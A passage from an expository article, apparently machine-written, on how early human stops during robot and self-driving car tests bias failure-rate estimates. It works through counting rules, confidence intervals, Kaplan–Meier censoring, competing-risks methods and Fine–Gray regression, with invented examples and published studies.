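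In their worked example, 500 trials produce no known bad outcome and 12 interventions that leave the outcome open, so the failure rate is between 0 and 2.4%. A laboratory could truthfully report either "no failures in 500 trials" or "up to 12" from these data. Either could be right, since the complete sample would have had no failures if all 12 stops were needless and 12 if none were.

Yang and colleagues credit the idea of expressing uncertainty about unseen outcomes in this way to *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), a book by the economist Charles Manski. Manski's reasoning applies to any data with missing outcomes, such as a survey in which some people refuse to state their income. Split the probability of failure into the part that the evaluator can see and the part that they cannot:

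$$P(\text{fail}) = P(\text{fail} \mid \text{seen})\,P(\text{seen}) + P(\text{fail} \mid \text{unseen})\,P(\text{unseen}).$$

The data supply every term except $P(\text{fail} \mid \text{unseen})$. If $q$ is that missing term, the first invented robot's failure rate is $0.02 + 0.125q$, which ranges from 0.02 when $q = 0$ to 0.145 when $q = 1$. Such a quantity is called partially identified, because even unlimited data of the same kind would narrow it only to a range.

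To narrow the range, the evaluator has to add an assumption. A mild one is that the supervisor is at least as likely to stop a trial that would fail as one that would succeed ($s \geq f$). Dropping the stopped trials then gives a rate no higher than the true one, so it can serve as the lower end of the range. For the first robot, this raises the lower end only from 2.0% to 2.3%, which hardly seems worth the added assumption. For the second, it raises the lower end from 9% to 12.5%, so the range excludes the true rate of 10%, because the nervous supervisor violates the assumption. The wide range avoids this error because it assumes nothing about the supervisor.

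Depending on how each robot's stops are counted, the second robot's failure rate minus the first's could be as low as 9 − 14.5 = −5.5 percentage points or as high as 37 − 2 = 35. This range includes zero, so the data are compatible with equally good robots. One robot has the lower failure rate no matter how the stops are counted only if the two robots' ranges do not overlap.

### Why the range is not a confidence interval

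The completion range describes only the 200 trials the evaluator ran. It includes uncertainty about how the stopped trials would have ended, but not the chance variation between one set of 200 trials and another. A confidence interval accounts for that variation by showing which long-run failure rates are compatible with the sample.

Even when no trial is stopped, the limited number of trials leaves uncertainty about the failure rate. If a robot completes 20 trials with no failure and no stop, the completion range is a single point, 0%, but the true failure rate could be higher. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, gives the 95% upper confidence limit after $n$ trials without a failure as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. It reports limits of 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50.

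Suppose the first hypothetical robot had run 20,000 trials, with 400 failures and 2,500 stops. Chance matters much less with so many trials, but the completion range is still 2% to 14.5%, because the shares of failures and stops are the same and the evaluator still doesn't know how the stopped trials would have ended.

An evaluator who wants one cautious figure can count all stops as failures and then compute an upper confidence limit. In the example with 12 interventions in 500 trials, Yang and colleagues obtain an exact one-sided 95% upper limit of about 3.86%. At that failure rate, 12 or fewer failures in 500 trials would happen 5% of the time, and at any higher rate so few would be less likely. Counting the 12 as successes instead gives a limit of about 0.6%, less than a sixth as high.

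Another common method is the interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. The textbook alternative, the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, works badly near 0% and 100%, as *Physical AI* warns. After a run with no failures it even shrinks to nothing. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, Wilson's upper limit is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} + z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

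The constant $z$ sets the confidence level. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot control programs automatically, uses $z = 1.96$ for two-sided 95% intervals. For a one-sided 95% upper limit, $z$ is 1.645.

With 4 failures in 200 trials the formula gives an upper limit of 4.4%, and with 29 in 200 it gives 19.1%. Dropping the 25 stops and using 4 in 175 gives 5.0%. An evaluator who counted the stops as successes could state with "95% confidence" that the failure rate is below 4.4%, when it is 10%. The 4.4% is a valid limit on the failure rate with supervision, which is 2%, but not on the rate without it. Counting the stops as failures gives a limit that does cover the true rate, though it is nearly twice as high. With 20,000 trials in the same proportions that limit would fall to 14.9%, and no number of further trials would bring it below 14.5%.

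Even a few stops can decide whether a robot passes a safety threshold. Yang and colleagues describe a hypothetical warehouse robot that commits 2 unsafe actions in 1,000 trials. Its Wilson upper limit is 0.60%, below the required 1%. If a supervisor had also stopped 3 of the other trials early, counting those as unsafe would make 5 in 1,000 and raise the limit to 1.02%, so the robot would fail. The evaluator would have to know how those 3 trials would have ended, or run more trials, before calling the robot safe by this standard.

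All these limits assume that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous period of operation. Stops probably make this worse, since a supervisor who has just seen a near miss is likely to stop trials sooner for the next hour. The 25 stops in the invented data might then have clustered in a single afternoon. Yang and colleagues call for methods that allow for this dependence, for example by treating a whole session as the unit of analysis.

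### Two published scoring rules

Researchers who publish robot results usually choose a counting rule without discussing it at length, and the consequences depend mostly on how many stops there were. In the first tissue tests of *EndoRSI*, an endoscope robot had to travel through sections of pig windpipe. Four control programs made 84 attempts, of which 34 were unsuccessful. The operator recorded 31 of those as ordinary failures and 3 as emergency stops, and the researchers analysed all 34 as failures, which is 40.5%. If they had counted the stops as successes, the figure would have been 31 in 84, or 36.9%. Dropping them would have given 31 in 81, or 38.3%. (These are shares across all four programs together. The best one succeeded in all 21 of its attempts.)

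With only 3 stops, the choice of how to count them changes the result by less than four percentage points. Counting them as failures also suits the task, because success means reaching the other end, and a robot that someone had to stop did not reach it.

The 40.5% is a less certain measure of what the robot would have done alone than the 3 stops suggest, because a human also ended the 31 ordinary failures. *EndoRSI* defines an ordinary failure as an unsuccessful attempt that ended for manual takeover. If the operator always waited until the attempt was hopeless, all 31 are known failures. If the operator sometimes took over when the robot might still have recovered, some of them belong among the stops, and the lower end of the completion range drops below 36.9%.

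In the same project's earlier tests on a silicone model, the first generation of the learned program succeeded in 2 of 21 attempts, with 14 ordinary failures and 5 emergency stops. The second generation succeeded in 8 of 21, with no emergency stops. If the ordinary failures are taken as known, the first generation's completion range for failure runs from 14 of 21 (66.7%), if all 5 stopped attempts would have succeeded, to 19 of 21 (90.5%), if all 5 would have failed. The second generation failed in 13 of 21 (61.9%), so it did better in these trials however the stopped attempts would have ended. But if all 5 would have succeeded, its advantage is a single attempt, and 21 attempts each cannot establish a difference that small.

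The researchers halted one configuration after 16 emergency stops in a row. They counted all 16 attempts as failures and reported a success rate of 0%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 0% to 19.4%. The completion range for failure is an uninformative 0% to 100%, and dropping the stops leaves no trials at all. There is little doubt that the configuration was bad, though, because the recorded commands show the endoscope lunging forward in every attempt, typically within 0.15 seconds of the start. The Wilson interval depends on the decision to count every stop as a failure, which is reasonable here because of these logs but could not be justified from the counts alone.

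The project's rates also leave out two emergency stops that happened during movement checks before the tissue experiment began. Counting them as failures of the best program would have changed its record from 21 successes in 21 attempts to 21 in 23. Leaving out such checks is normal, as long as the rules exclude them beforehand.

*WildOS*, which tests an outdoor robot that searches for objects, counts only some interventions as failures. A run fails if the robot does not reach the goal within 1,200 seconds, or if the operator has to stop it to prevent a collision. If the robot stalls, the operator moves it a few metres and the run continues. This help counts against the robot only through the time it takes and a separate tally of interventions.

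They used this rule in a test where a parked car blocked the shorter of two trails. *WildOS* finished all three of its runs without help. The comparison system, which steers by camera images and has no memory of where it has been, kept returning to the blocked trail and needed one intervention in each of its three runs. It reached the goal after each intervention, so neither system failed a run under the published rule.

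That result is misleading as an unassisted failure rate, and *WildOS* does not present it as one. The paper states that the comparison system would not have finished without the intervention, and that the gap in autonomy is the meaningful result. On that judgement, the comparison system's unassisted failure rate in the test is 3 in 3. The two-armed manipulation tests mentioned earlier would have recorded the same rate, because they count any manual correction as a failure. The judgement is well supported, since the robot had been going back and forth for at least a minute with no sign of a way out, but nobody saw what would have happened without the intervention. Three runs are also very few. Even if all three were certain failures, the exact one-sided 95% lower limit on the failure rate would be about 37%.

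## Treating stops as censored observations

The counting rules ignore when a stop happened. A trial that a supervisor stopped at second 40 had already run two-thirds of its time without failing, which is better evidence of safety than one stopped at second 20. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses the stop time by treating each stopped trial as right-censored, so it stays in the risk set until the stop.

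The evaluator looks at each second in which a failure happened, and divides the number of trials that got through that second by the number running just before it. Multiplying these shares together gives the survival curve:

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of failures at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the size of the risk set. In the invented 200 trials, failures happen at three times.

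| Second | Running just before | Failures | Share that get through | Survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 200 | 2 | 198/200 = 0.9900 | 0.990 |
| 35 | 183 | 1 | 182/183 = 0.9945 | 0.985 |
| 50 | 172 | 1 | 171/172 = 0.9942 | 0.979 |

Survival at second 60 is 0.979, so the estimated failure rate is 2.1%. Stops have no rows and only shrink the risk set, so the failure at second 35 is counted out of 183 trials instead of 198. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to compute this curve's standard error, gives about 1 percentage point. The approximate 95% interval is 0.1% to 4.2%, which excludes the true unassisted failure rate of 10%.

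### What the method fills in for a stopped trial

Like the counting rules, the estimator has to fill in the missing part of each stopped trial, and it does so using the trials that ran longer. It looks more principled than those rules because it uses every second of running time, medical statisticians rely on it, and standard software plots its curve with a confidence interval.

When stops are treated as censored, each trial starts with a weight of 1. After 15 trials are stopped at second 20, their weight is divided equally among the 183 still running, so each of those now counts as 198/183, or 1.08 trials. After 10 more stops at second 40, each of the remaining 172 counts as 1.14. The four failures therefore count as 2 + 1.08 + 1.14 = 4.23, which gives an estimated failure rate of 4.23/200, or 2.1%. Of the 25 stopped trials, 16 would have failed, but together they add only 0.23 of a failure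 to the estimate, as if fewer than 1% would have.

Different stop times would hardly have improved the estimate. If all 25 stops had come at the start, it would equal the rate with stops dropped, 2.3%. If they had all come after the last failure, it would equal the rate with stops counted as successes, 2.0%. Any other timing gives an estimate in between. For the other invented robots, the same limits put Robot 2's estimate between 9% and 12.5% and Robot 3's between 2% and 2.5%. Robot 3 really fails twice as often as Robot 2, so survival analysis ranks them as wrongly as counting does.

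The error cannot be detected from the data. Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring*, point out that if censoring is independent, the expected share of cases still under observation at time $t$ is $S(t)G(t)$, where $G(t)$ is the probability that censoring has not happened by then. In the invented data, 171 of 200 trials (0.855) were still running at the end. Applying the Kaplan–Meier method to the stops instead of the failures gives $G = 0.873$, and $0.979 \times 0.873 = 0.855$, which matches the observed share. But 90% of the trials would really have ended well and the supervisor left 95% of those alone, and $0.90 \times 0.95$ is also 0.855. Only the assumption of independent censoring favours the first explanation.

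### Stops that say nothing about failure

The assumption is reasonable for some stops. If an operator halts whatever is running when the shift ends, the robot was no more likely to fail in that trial than in any other that had lasted as long. The same is true of scheduled stops, such as an hourly camera calibration, and usually of stops caused by a flat battery.

The invented network link that breaks at second 40 in one running trial out of ten is a stop of this kind. Half of the 20 failures happen earlier, so 190 trials are running when the link breaks. It cuts off 19, and 9 of the other 171 go on to fail. The estimator gives

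$$\frac{190}{200} \times \frac{162}{171} = 0.90,$$

a failure rate of exactly 10%, whereas dropping the 19 trials gave 10.5%.

Even these stops need checking. A robot that tries a grasp five times drains its battery faster than one that succeeds at once, so a flat battery may be a sign that the robot was struggling. An operator may let a smooth trial finish after the shift ends but halt a clumsy one. Kubota and colleagues state a weaker form of the assumption, in which censoring only has to be independent among cases that share the same recorded circumstances. If an operator stops more trials with wet cups because the cups are wet, separate curves for wet and dry cups would deal with it. Weighting the trials extends this idea to circumstances that change during a trial. Separate curves do not help if the operator stops a trial because the gripper is slipping and nobody has recorded the slipping.

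An evaluator who logs the reason for each stop, which takes one column, can censor the harmless stops and count the rest first as failures and then as successes. Suppose the log shows that 5 of the 10 stops at second 40 happened because a shift ended. Censoring those 5 gives a failure rate of 12.0% if the other 20 stops count as failures and 2.0% if they count as successes. This narrows the range from 2.0%–14.5% to 2.0%–12.0%.

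### Failures per hour

Engineers often report failures per hour instead of the share of trials that fail. If the hazard is constant, the estimated rate is the number of failures divided by the time the robot ran on its own. The 200 invented trials contain 11,075 seconds of autonomous running, or 3.08 hours.

| What counts as an event | Events | Rate per hour | Mean time between events | Implied failures per 60-second trial |
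|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 4 | 1.3 | 46 minutes | 2.1% |
| Failures and stops | 29 | 9.4 | 6.4 minutes | 14.5% |

The last column is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the rate and $t$ is one minute. A constant rate would have to be 6.3 failures per hour to produce the true 10%, nearly five times the rate that counts only failures. Dividing 4 failures by the total running time censors every stopped trial at its stop, which causes the same problem as in the survival curve. An exact 95% interval for 4 events in 3.08 hours runs from 0.35 to 3.3 per hour, which also excludes 6.3.

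A constant failure rate also assumes that an hour made up of sixty short trials carries the same risk as one continuous hour. This is wrong for a robot that mostly fails while grasping, since an hour of short trials contains more grasps. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a constant rate per mile to a finished version of a self-driving car in unchanging conditions. Robot developers, however, often update the control program every few days, so a single rate averages over several versions of the robot.

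Hourly rates also favour slow robots. Suppose two robots each drop one cup in ten, but one takes 20 seconds per cup and the other takes 40. The fast robot drops 18 cups an hour and the slow one 9, so the slow one seems twice as reliable, though a café that needs 100 cups cleared will have about ten dropped by either robot. The hourly rate is more useful when the danger depends on time spent near the robot, as it does for a person who shares a table with it all day.

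### Robots that carry on after help

Many robots continue after a person helps them, so one session can contain several failures and stops. The usual summary is the mean time between failures or assists (MTBF/A), which divides running time by the number of failures or assists. To use Kaplan–Meier, an evaluator can restart the clock after each event and treat each stretch of running time as a separate observation.

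Time a person spends helping the robot should not count as running time. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) had a low-cost arm move a cube from a table to a tray and back again, so that each task set up the next. They compared two rules for calling a person. Under one, the arm called for help only when the cube was out of reach, and under the other, it also called after two failures in a row. They paused the session clock while a person helped, logged that time separately, and excluded three earlier sessions in which the clock had kept running.

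Without a retry limit, the robot ran for 30.9 minutes with 5 interventions, an average of 6.2 minutes per intervention. With the limit, it ran for 20.1 minutes with 6 interventions, an average of about 3.4 minutes. The reported figures for human time per success imply that people spent about 1.4 minutes helping without the limit and 3.6 minutes with it, including one repair of 130 seconds. If the clock had kept running while people helped, the averages would have been about 6.5 and 4.0 minutes. The retry-limit average would have risen by 18% only because it included the time people spent helping.

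Failures and assists can also overlap. Without the retry limit, 10 of the 47 attempts failed, and people stepped in mainly because the robot had knocked the cube out of reach. Adding the 10 failures to the 5 interventions therefore counts some mishaps twice. If every intervention had followed one of the 10 failures, the correct total would be 10 rather than 15, and the mean time between failures or assists would be 3.1 minutes instead of 2.1. An evaluator needs a rule for when to count a failure and the help that follows it as one event.

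Telrandhe and Sharma also checked whether failures came in streaks. Attempts to place the cube right after a failed placement succeeded 8 times in 13, compared with 28 in 47 for all placements. They found no sign of streaks, but 13 retries are too few to rule them out. If a failure doesn't help predict the outcome of the next attempt, stopping after two failures in a row is close to independent censoring for the attempt the robot would have made next.

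Interventions did bunch together. Five of the six under the retry limit came from one session, whereas the usual confidence intervals assume independent events.

A common remedy is the bootstrap over whole episodes. The evaluator draws episodes at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculates the rate. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. Suppose the 200 invented trials came from ten sessions of 20 and all 4 failures happened in one of them. Redrawing single trials gives an interval for the supervised failure rate of about 0.5% to 4%. Redrawing whole sessions gives 0% to 6%, because about a third of the redrawn sets omit the bad session and a few include it three times.

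### A clock that runs to success

Arkhangelskiy, of Positronic Robotics, used both Kaplan–Meier curves and this kind of bootstrap in PhAIL (Physical AI Leaderboard), a benchmark published in May 2026. An industrial-style arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, under four publicly available control programs: OpenPI, GR00T, ACT and SmolVLA. All four were further trained on the same 449 demonstrations, which total about 13 hours. The data cover about 995 episodes, including 396 in which a person steered the same arm by remote control as a reference.

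The software blinds the operator by picking the next program at random. Each episode has a time limit of 30 seconds per item, roughly ten times what a person needs. Afterwards the operator records how many items arrived and whether the episode ended in success, a safety stop or a timeout. An automatic detector finds when each item was placed. Its count differed from the operator's in 422 episodes, and a single reviewer checked those on video. Unlike the operator, the reviewer could recognise programs by how the robot moved.

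The clock runs from one successful placement to the next. Arkhangelskiy censors timeouts. For a safety stop, or an item that the robot loses for good, he records a completed observation with an infinite time to success, meaning that the placement never succeeds.

Suppose a robot attempts ten placements, of which seven succeed within 20 seconds and three end in a safety stop at second 5. Censoring the three stops would remove them from the risk set, and the curve of successes would climb to 100%. Arkhangelskiy instead gives stopped placements an infinite completion time, so they stay in the risk set and the curve levels off at 70%. This replaces the assumption that a stopped placement would have succeeded as often as the others with the assumption that it would never have succeeded, so a needless stop counts against the robot.

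"Censored" therefore has a different meaning from the one it has in a study of failures.

| How the trial ends | Clock runs to failure | Clock runs to success |
|---|---|---|
| Time runs out with nothing broken and the job unfinished | Reached the limit without failing | Censored, because success might have come later |
| A person stops it | Censored, because failure might have come later | Infinite time in PhAIL, so a failure |

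If unfinished work counts as a failure, the trial in the first row fails at the time limit. If a study censored timeouts and used Kaplan–Meier, readers should check which clock it used before comparing its curve with another study's.

Arkhangelskiy's main results use the average time per placement, with times capped at 240 seconds, so each safety stop counts as a 240-second placement. He then divides the human time by the robot's time for each object and averages these ratios.

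| Who or what controls the arm | Episodes that a safety stop ended | Mean time per placement | Speed relative to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | n/a | 10.5 s | 100% |
| OpenPI | 4.2% | 77.7 s | 13.8% |
| GR00T | 4.2% | 77.2 s | 13.3% |
| ACT | 2.0% | 100.9 s | 10.5% |
| SmolVLA | 18.6% | 165.8 s | 6.4% |

The best programs were about seven times slower than the person. SmolVLA was clearly the worst, and OpenPI and GR00T were too close to separate. ACT had few safety stops but lost the largest share of items outside the bins, 5.7%, so a single failure rate would not show how differently the programs fail. Timeouts were the most common type of failure for every program, ending 64% to 89% of episodes.

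The ranking depends on the summary used, so ACT comes third by average time but first by the chance that it completes a placement sooner than the person, because its successes tend to be either quick or very slow. Mean time between failures or assists rises as the evaluator extends the time limit from 30 to 240 seconds, even though the number of items per hour falls. Arkhangelskiy therefore compares whole curves, using the largest vertical gap between two programs' curves for each object. He resampled his own episodes and estimated that this test would usually separate GR00T from ACT with 25 episodes per program and object, and OpenPI from ACT with 30. Success rates at 30 or 60 seconds did not reliably separate either pair, even with 30 episodes.

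Placements within an episode were strongly correlated. An episode contained about 4.4 placements on average, and Arkhangelskiy's calibration implies that these carried about as much information as two independent ones. He therefore resamples whole episodes. The correlation also affects the censoring, which resampling does not fix. Because the time limit applies to the whole episode, slow placements leave less time for the last one, which would probably have been slow too. If the limit cuts that placement off, Kaplan–Meier treats it like any other placement that had lasted as long. The curves may therefore make the slower programs look slightly better than they are.

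### The same robot under different supervisors

Even blinded operators may differ in when they press the button. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested this with 27 people who supervised a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. The researchers had recorded the robot's runs in advance, so all participants saw the same behaviour until they intervened. Each tunnel contained a difficulty, such as a dead end, that the robot would run into. Participants could intervene once per tunnel, by giving the robot a point to drive to.

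The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier (p = 0.006 for the effect of expertise) than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who tended to wait and see whether the robot would recover. The published test seems to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person contributed four, so the evidence is probably weaker than this p-value implies. The tunnel affected when people stepped in more than their experience did.

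Because this was a simulation, the researchers could continue each trial both with and without the human's help, which is impossible with a real robot. The robot did not explore significantly more ground, in the statistical sense, after a novice intervened than it did alone. In one tunnel it did better alone than with human help, because its only serious mistake came near the end and most people intervened before then. Novices were about as confident in their interventions as experienced participants, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, so an operator's confidence is a poor guide to whether a stop was necessary.

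These results come from a small group, and waiting does little harm when the danger is a robot stuck in a tunnel. People standing near a moving arm may behave differently. To see how supervision affects the estimate, suppose a more watchful supervisor of the invented robot had also stopped the trials that failed at seconds 35 and 50. Only the two failures at second 15 would remain, and the failure rate estimated from the survival curve would fall from 2.1% to 1.0%. Under the relaxed supervisor from the earlier example, who catches half of the coming failures, it would be just over 5%. The robot's true failure rate is 10% in all three cases, so censoring the stops makes a robot look safer when its supervisor catches more of the coming failures.

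### Disengagement records in California

Supervisors differ even more across companies and years, and California's records of self-driving car tests cover both. Since 2014 the state has let companies test these cars on public roads with a driver ready to take over, and has required annual reports of disengagements. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology has failed or because safe operation requires it.

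Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) analysed these reports for four companies from December 2017 to November 2019 in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*.

| Company | Vehicles | Disengagements | Thousands of miles | Disengagements per thousand miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,279 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 191 | 0.225 |
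| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 98 | 0.593 |

A car keeps driving after a disengagement, so the events repeat, and the rate may change as the software improves. Hong and colleagues modelled the rate for vehicle $i$ on day $t$ as

$$\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_0(t)\,x_i(t),$$

where $x_i(t)$ is the distance that the vehicle drove that day, in thousands of miles, and $\lambda_0(t)$ is the company's disengagement rate per thousand miles. They found falling rates for Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI and a constant rate of about 0.6 for Zoox. They also tested whether some vehicles in a fleet were more prone to disengagements than others, by giving each vehicle its own random multiplier, and found little sign of it.

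Small amounts of driving make such curves unreliable. Pony AI's estimated rate starts near 10 per thousand miles and drops to about 0.1, but in the first 200 days all of its events came from two vehicles that were hardly driving. Hong and colleagues carefully show this uncertainty with wide bands around the curve. Their initial assumption that a lower disengagement rate is a sign of more reliable software is more doubtful.

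Zhao and colleagues had argued against this a year earlier. They accept that many disengagements are near misses and that the trend helps a company plan its testing, and they had forecast Waymo's disengagements from 51 months of data. But drivers also take over because they distrust the car or find the ride uncomfortable, and some dangerous moments end well by luck without the driver or the car noticing them. As the software improves, drivers may also pay less attention and trust the car more, so they miss more of the failures that remain. If the invented robot's unassisted failure rate rises from 10% to 12% while its supervisor becomes as relaxed as the one in the earlier example, the intervention rate falls from 12.5% to 6.9%.

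Zhao and colleagues also object to forecasts based on a falling trend, because an update can make the car worse and the forecast does not change until the next failure. They also warn that a company judged by its disengagement rate has an incentive to reduce disengagements instead of danger.

The reports are little help in telling necessary stops from needless ones. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that the 6,584 entries for 2023 contain only 312 distinct descriptions, because companies reuse standard wording. He also cites an analysis of the reports up to 2020, which found that test drivers started 80% of the disengagements, out of discomfort or as a precaution.

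California is moving away from disengagement reports. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) released what may be one of the last sets in February 2026, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) gives a total of more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* supports replacing the reports, which had led to overreporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The department adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. Companies must now report system failures that affect the driving task, with details that vary by permit type, according to Inside Global Tech. Some provisions applied at once and others follow over several months, as Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV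 rules* reports, so the records for 2026 may mix both kinds of report.

The new reports should contain fewer needless stops, since companies no longer report takeovers prompted only by a driver's unease. But the company now has to decide whether a system failure caused each takeover. For early stops, that decision is partly a guess about what the car would have done next, and the public will see only the cases the company counts.

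## Treating stops as a competing event

An evaluator who censors stopped trials is trying to estimate how often the robot would fail if nobody stopped it. The evaluator can instead treat a stop as one of the ways a trial ends, alongside failure and completion, and estimate how often trials end in failure and how often in a stop. These estimates require no assumption about how the stopped trials would have ended.

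This approach treats a stop as a competing event, after which nobody can observe the event of interest. The usual examples come from medicine. In a study of deaths from heart disease, a death from any other cause is a competing event (Austin, Lee and Fine, *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, 2016). *Competing Risks* (Lindqvist, 2006) traces the theory back to 1760, when the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli tried to separate the risk of dying from smallpox from the other risks of death.

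### A hazard and a share for each kind of ending

Each kind of ending has its own cause-specific hazard, which is the chance that a trial still running ends in that way in the next instant. In the invented trials, the hazard of about 0.5% calculated earlier for second 35 is the cause-specific hazard of failure. At second 20 the supervisor stopped 15 of 198 running trials, so the cause-specific hazard of a stop at that second is 7.6%. These figures are correct even if the supervisor stops the worst trials, because they describe only the trials still running under that supervisor.

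The cumulative incidence of failure is the probability that a trial has ended in failure by time $t$, given that a stop could have ended it sooner. To fail at second 35, a trial has to reach second 35 without failing or being stopped, and then fail. The Aalen–Johansen estimator, named after the statisticians Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen, multiplies these two probabilities at each event time and adds up the results:

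$$\hat{F}_j(t) = \sum_{t_i \le t} \hat{S}(t_i^-)\,\frac{d_{ji}}{n_i}.$$

Here $j$ is the kind of ending, $d_{ji}$ is the number of trials that end that way at time $t_i$, $n_i$ is the size of the risk set, and $\hat{S}(t_i^-)$ is the estimated share of trials that reach $t_i$ with neither a failure nor a stop.

| Second | Share still running | Event | Cause-specific hazard | Added to failures | Added to stops |
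|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 2 failures | 2/200 | 1.0% | |
| 20 | 99.0% | 15 stops | 15/198 | | 7.5% |
| 35 | 91.5% | 1 failure | 1/183 | 0.5% | |
| 40 | 91.0% | 10 stops | 10/182 | | 5.0% |
| 50 | 86.0% | 1 failure | 1/172 | 0.5% | |
| Total by 60 | | | | 2.0% | 12.5% |

The remaining 85.5% of trials reach the limit, so the three shares add up to 100%.

In this case the formula gives the same result as counting, because no trial leaves the data before second 60 for any other reason. The formula becomes useful when some trials do. Suppose again that 5 of the 10 stops at second 40 happened because a shift ended. If the evaluator censors those 5, the failure at second 50 counts as slightly more than one trial, and the estimator gives 2.01% failures and 10.0% supervisor's stops. We would expect these shares if no shift had ended during a trial.

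The Kaplan–Meier estimate for the same data was 2.1%. The difference is small here, but Kaplan–Meier assumes that a stopped trial could still have failed later, at the same rate as the trials that continued, whereas the cumulative incidence counts it as ended by the stop. Austin and colleagues warn that the Kaplan–Meier figure is too high when read as a share of cases. Suppose a supervisor stops 60 of 100 trials at second 20, and 30 of the other 40 fail at second 40. Kaplan–Meier gives 60% for stops and 75% for failures, which cannot both be shares of the same 100 trials. The cumulative incidences are 60% and 30%.

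According to *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, researchers have interpreted the Kaplan–Meier estimate as the probability of the event in an ideal world without the other events. For a robot, that is the probability of failure if no supervisor stopped the trial. The estimate is correct only if stops are independent of the failures that would have followed.

The cumulative incidences are the supervised failure rate (2.0%) and the intervention rate (12.5%). A laboratory can use them to estimate how many failures and stops to expect under the same supervisor, but neither measures how often the robot would fail alone.

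### Regression with competing events

Evaluators often want to know how the failure rate depends on a recorded factor, such as the object's weight or the control program. The standard tool is a proportional hazards model, which assumes each factor multiplies a hazard by a constant. With competing events, the analyst has to choose which hazard to model.

A cause-specific model describes the hazard of failure among the trials still running. Ordinary survival software can fit it if the analyst enters the stops as censored. But the share of trials that end in failure also depends on the hazard of a stop, so a factor that raises the cause-specific hazard of failure can leave that share unchanged or lower it.

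Jason Fine and Robert Gray published an alternative in 1999 that models the cumulative incidence directly. Their method keeps a stopped trial in the risk set after the stop, even though it can no longer fail. In the invented data, the risk set at second 35 has 198 trials instead of 183, and at second 50 it has 197 instead of 172. Multiplying the shares that get through gives

$$\frac{198}{200} \times \frac{197}{198} \times \frac{196}{197} = 0.98,$$

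which is a cumulative incidence of exactly 2.0%. The hazard computed from this larger risk set is the subdistribution hazard.

Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020) acknowledge in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* that keeping finished trials in the risk set has puzzled many people. They explain it with a reduction factor, the share of trials in this larger risk set that are still running. The subdistribution hazard is the cause-specific hazard times this factor, which is 183/198 (0.92) at second 35 and 172/197 (0.87) at second 50. The two hazards are equal at the start, when the factor is 1, and diverge as stops accumulate and the factor falls.

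The choice of model can change the estimated effect considerably. Putter and colleagues analysed 1,835 adults with chronic myeloid leukaemia, of whom 421 relapsed and 641 died without relapsing. The relapse hazard ratio between high-risk and low-risk patients was about 3.1 in the cause-specific model and about 1.9 in the Fine–Gray model. High-risk patients were also much more likely to die before they could relapse, which reduced the number of relapses in that group. Similarly, a clumsy robot can record fewer failures than it otherwise would if its clumsiness also leads people to stop it more often.

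In a hypothetical comparison, two control programs each run 100 trials. Program A is never stopped, and 10 of its trials fail at second 30. Program B starts each trial with a wide swing that is unrelated to later failures but alarms the supervisor, who stops 50 trials at second 10. Of the other 50, 5 fail at second 30. The cause-specific hazard at second 30 is 10% for both programs. The Fine–Gray model compares 10 in 100 with 5 in 100, which makes program B look twice as safe even though the programs differ only in the swing.

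Austin and colleagues suggest cause-specific models for questions about causes and the Fine–Gray model for a patient's prognosis. In an article, Statistical Horizons argues that Fine–Gray regression is not valid for causal inference and can be completely misleading. The Fine–Gray model suits a robotics laboratory that wants to predict how many supervised trials with heavy or light objects will end in failure. An evaluator who wants to know whether a program makes failures more likely should prefer the cause-specific model.

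The cause-specific model still has the problem of informative stops. In the earlier example, two identical programs had supervised failure rates of 5% and 2% because the supervisor trusted one and watched the other closely. Both regression models would estimate that the trusted program fails more than twice as often.

### What happens to events at infinite time

PhAIL, the bin-to-bin benchmark described earlier, measures time to success and gives a safety stop an infinite time. The Fine–Gray risk set treats competing events the same way, since a stopped attempt never succeeds and never leaves the risk set. Putter and colleagues note that, if nothing is censored, replacing the time of each competing event with infinity produces that risk set. A Kaplan–Meier curve from such data is therefore the cumulative incidence of success.

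Timeouts complicate this, because Arkhangelskiy censors them. A timed-out placement leaves the risk set, but a stopped one stays in it forever, so stopped placements make up a growing share of the risk set. Consider 100 invented placements:

| Second | What happens | Still in progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 safety stops | 80 |
| 10 | 40 successes | 40 |
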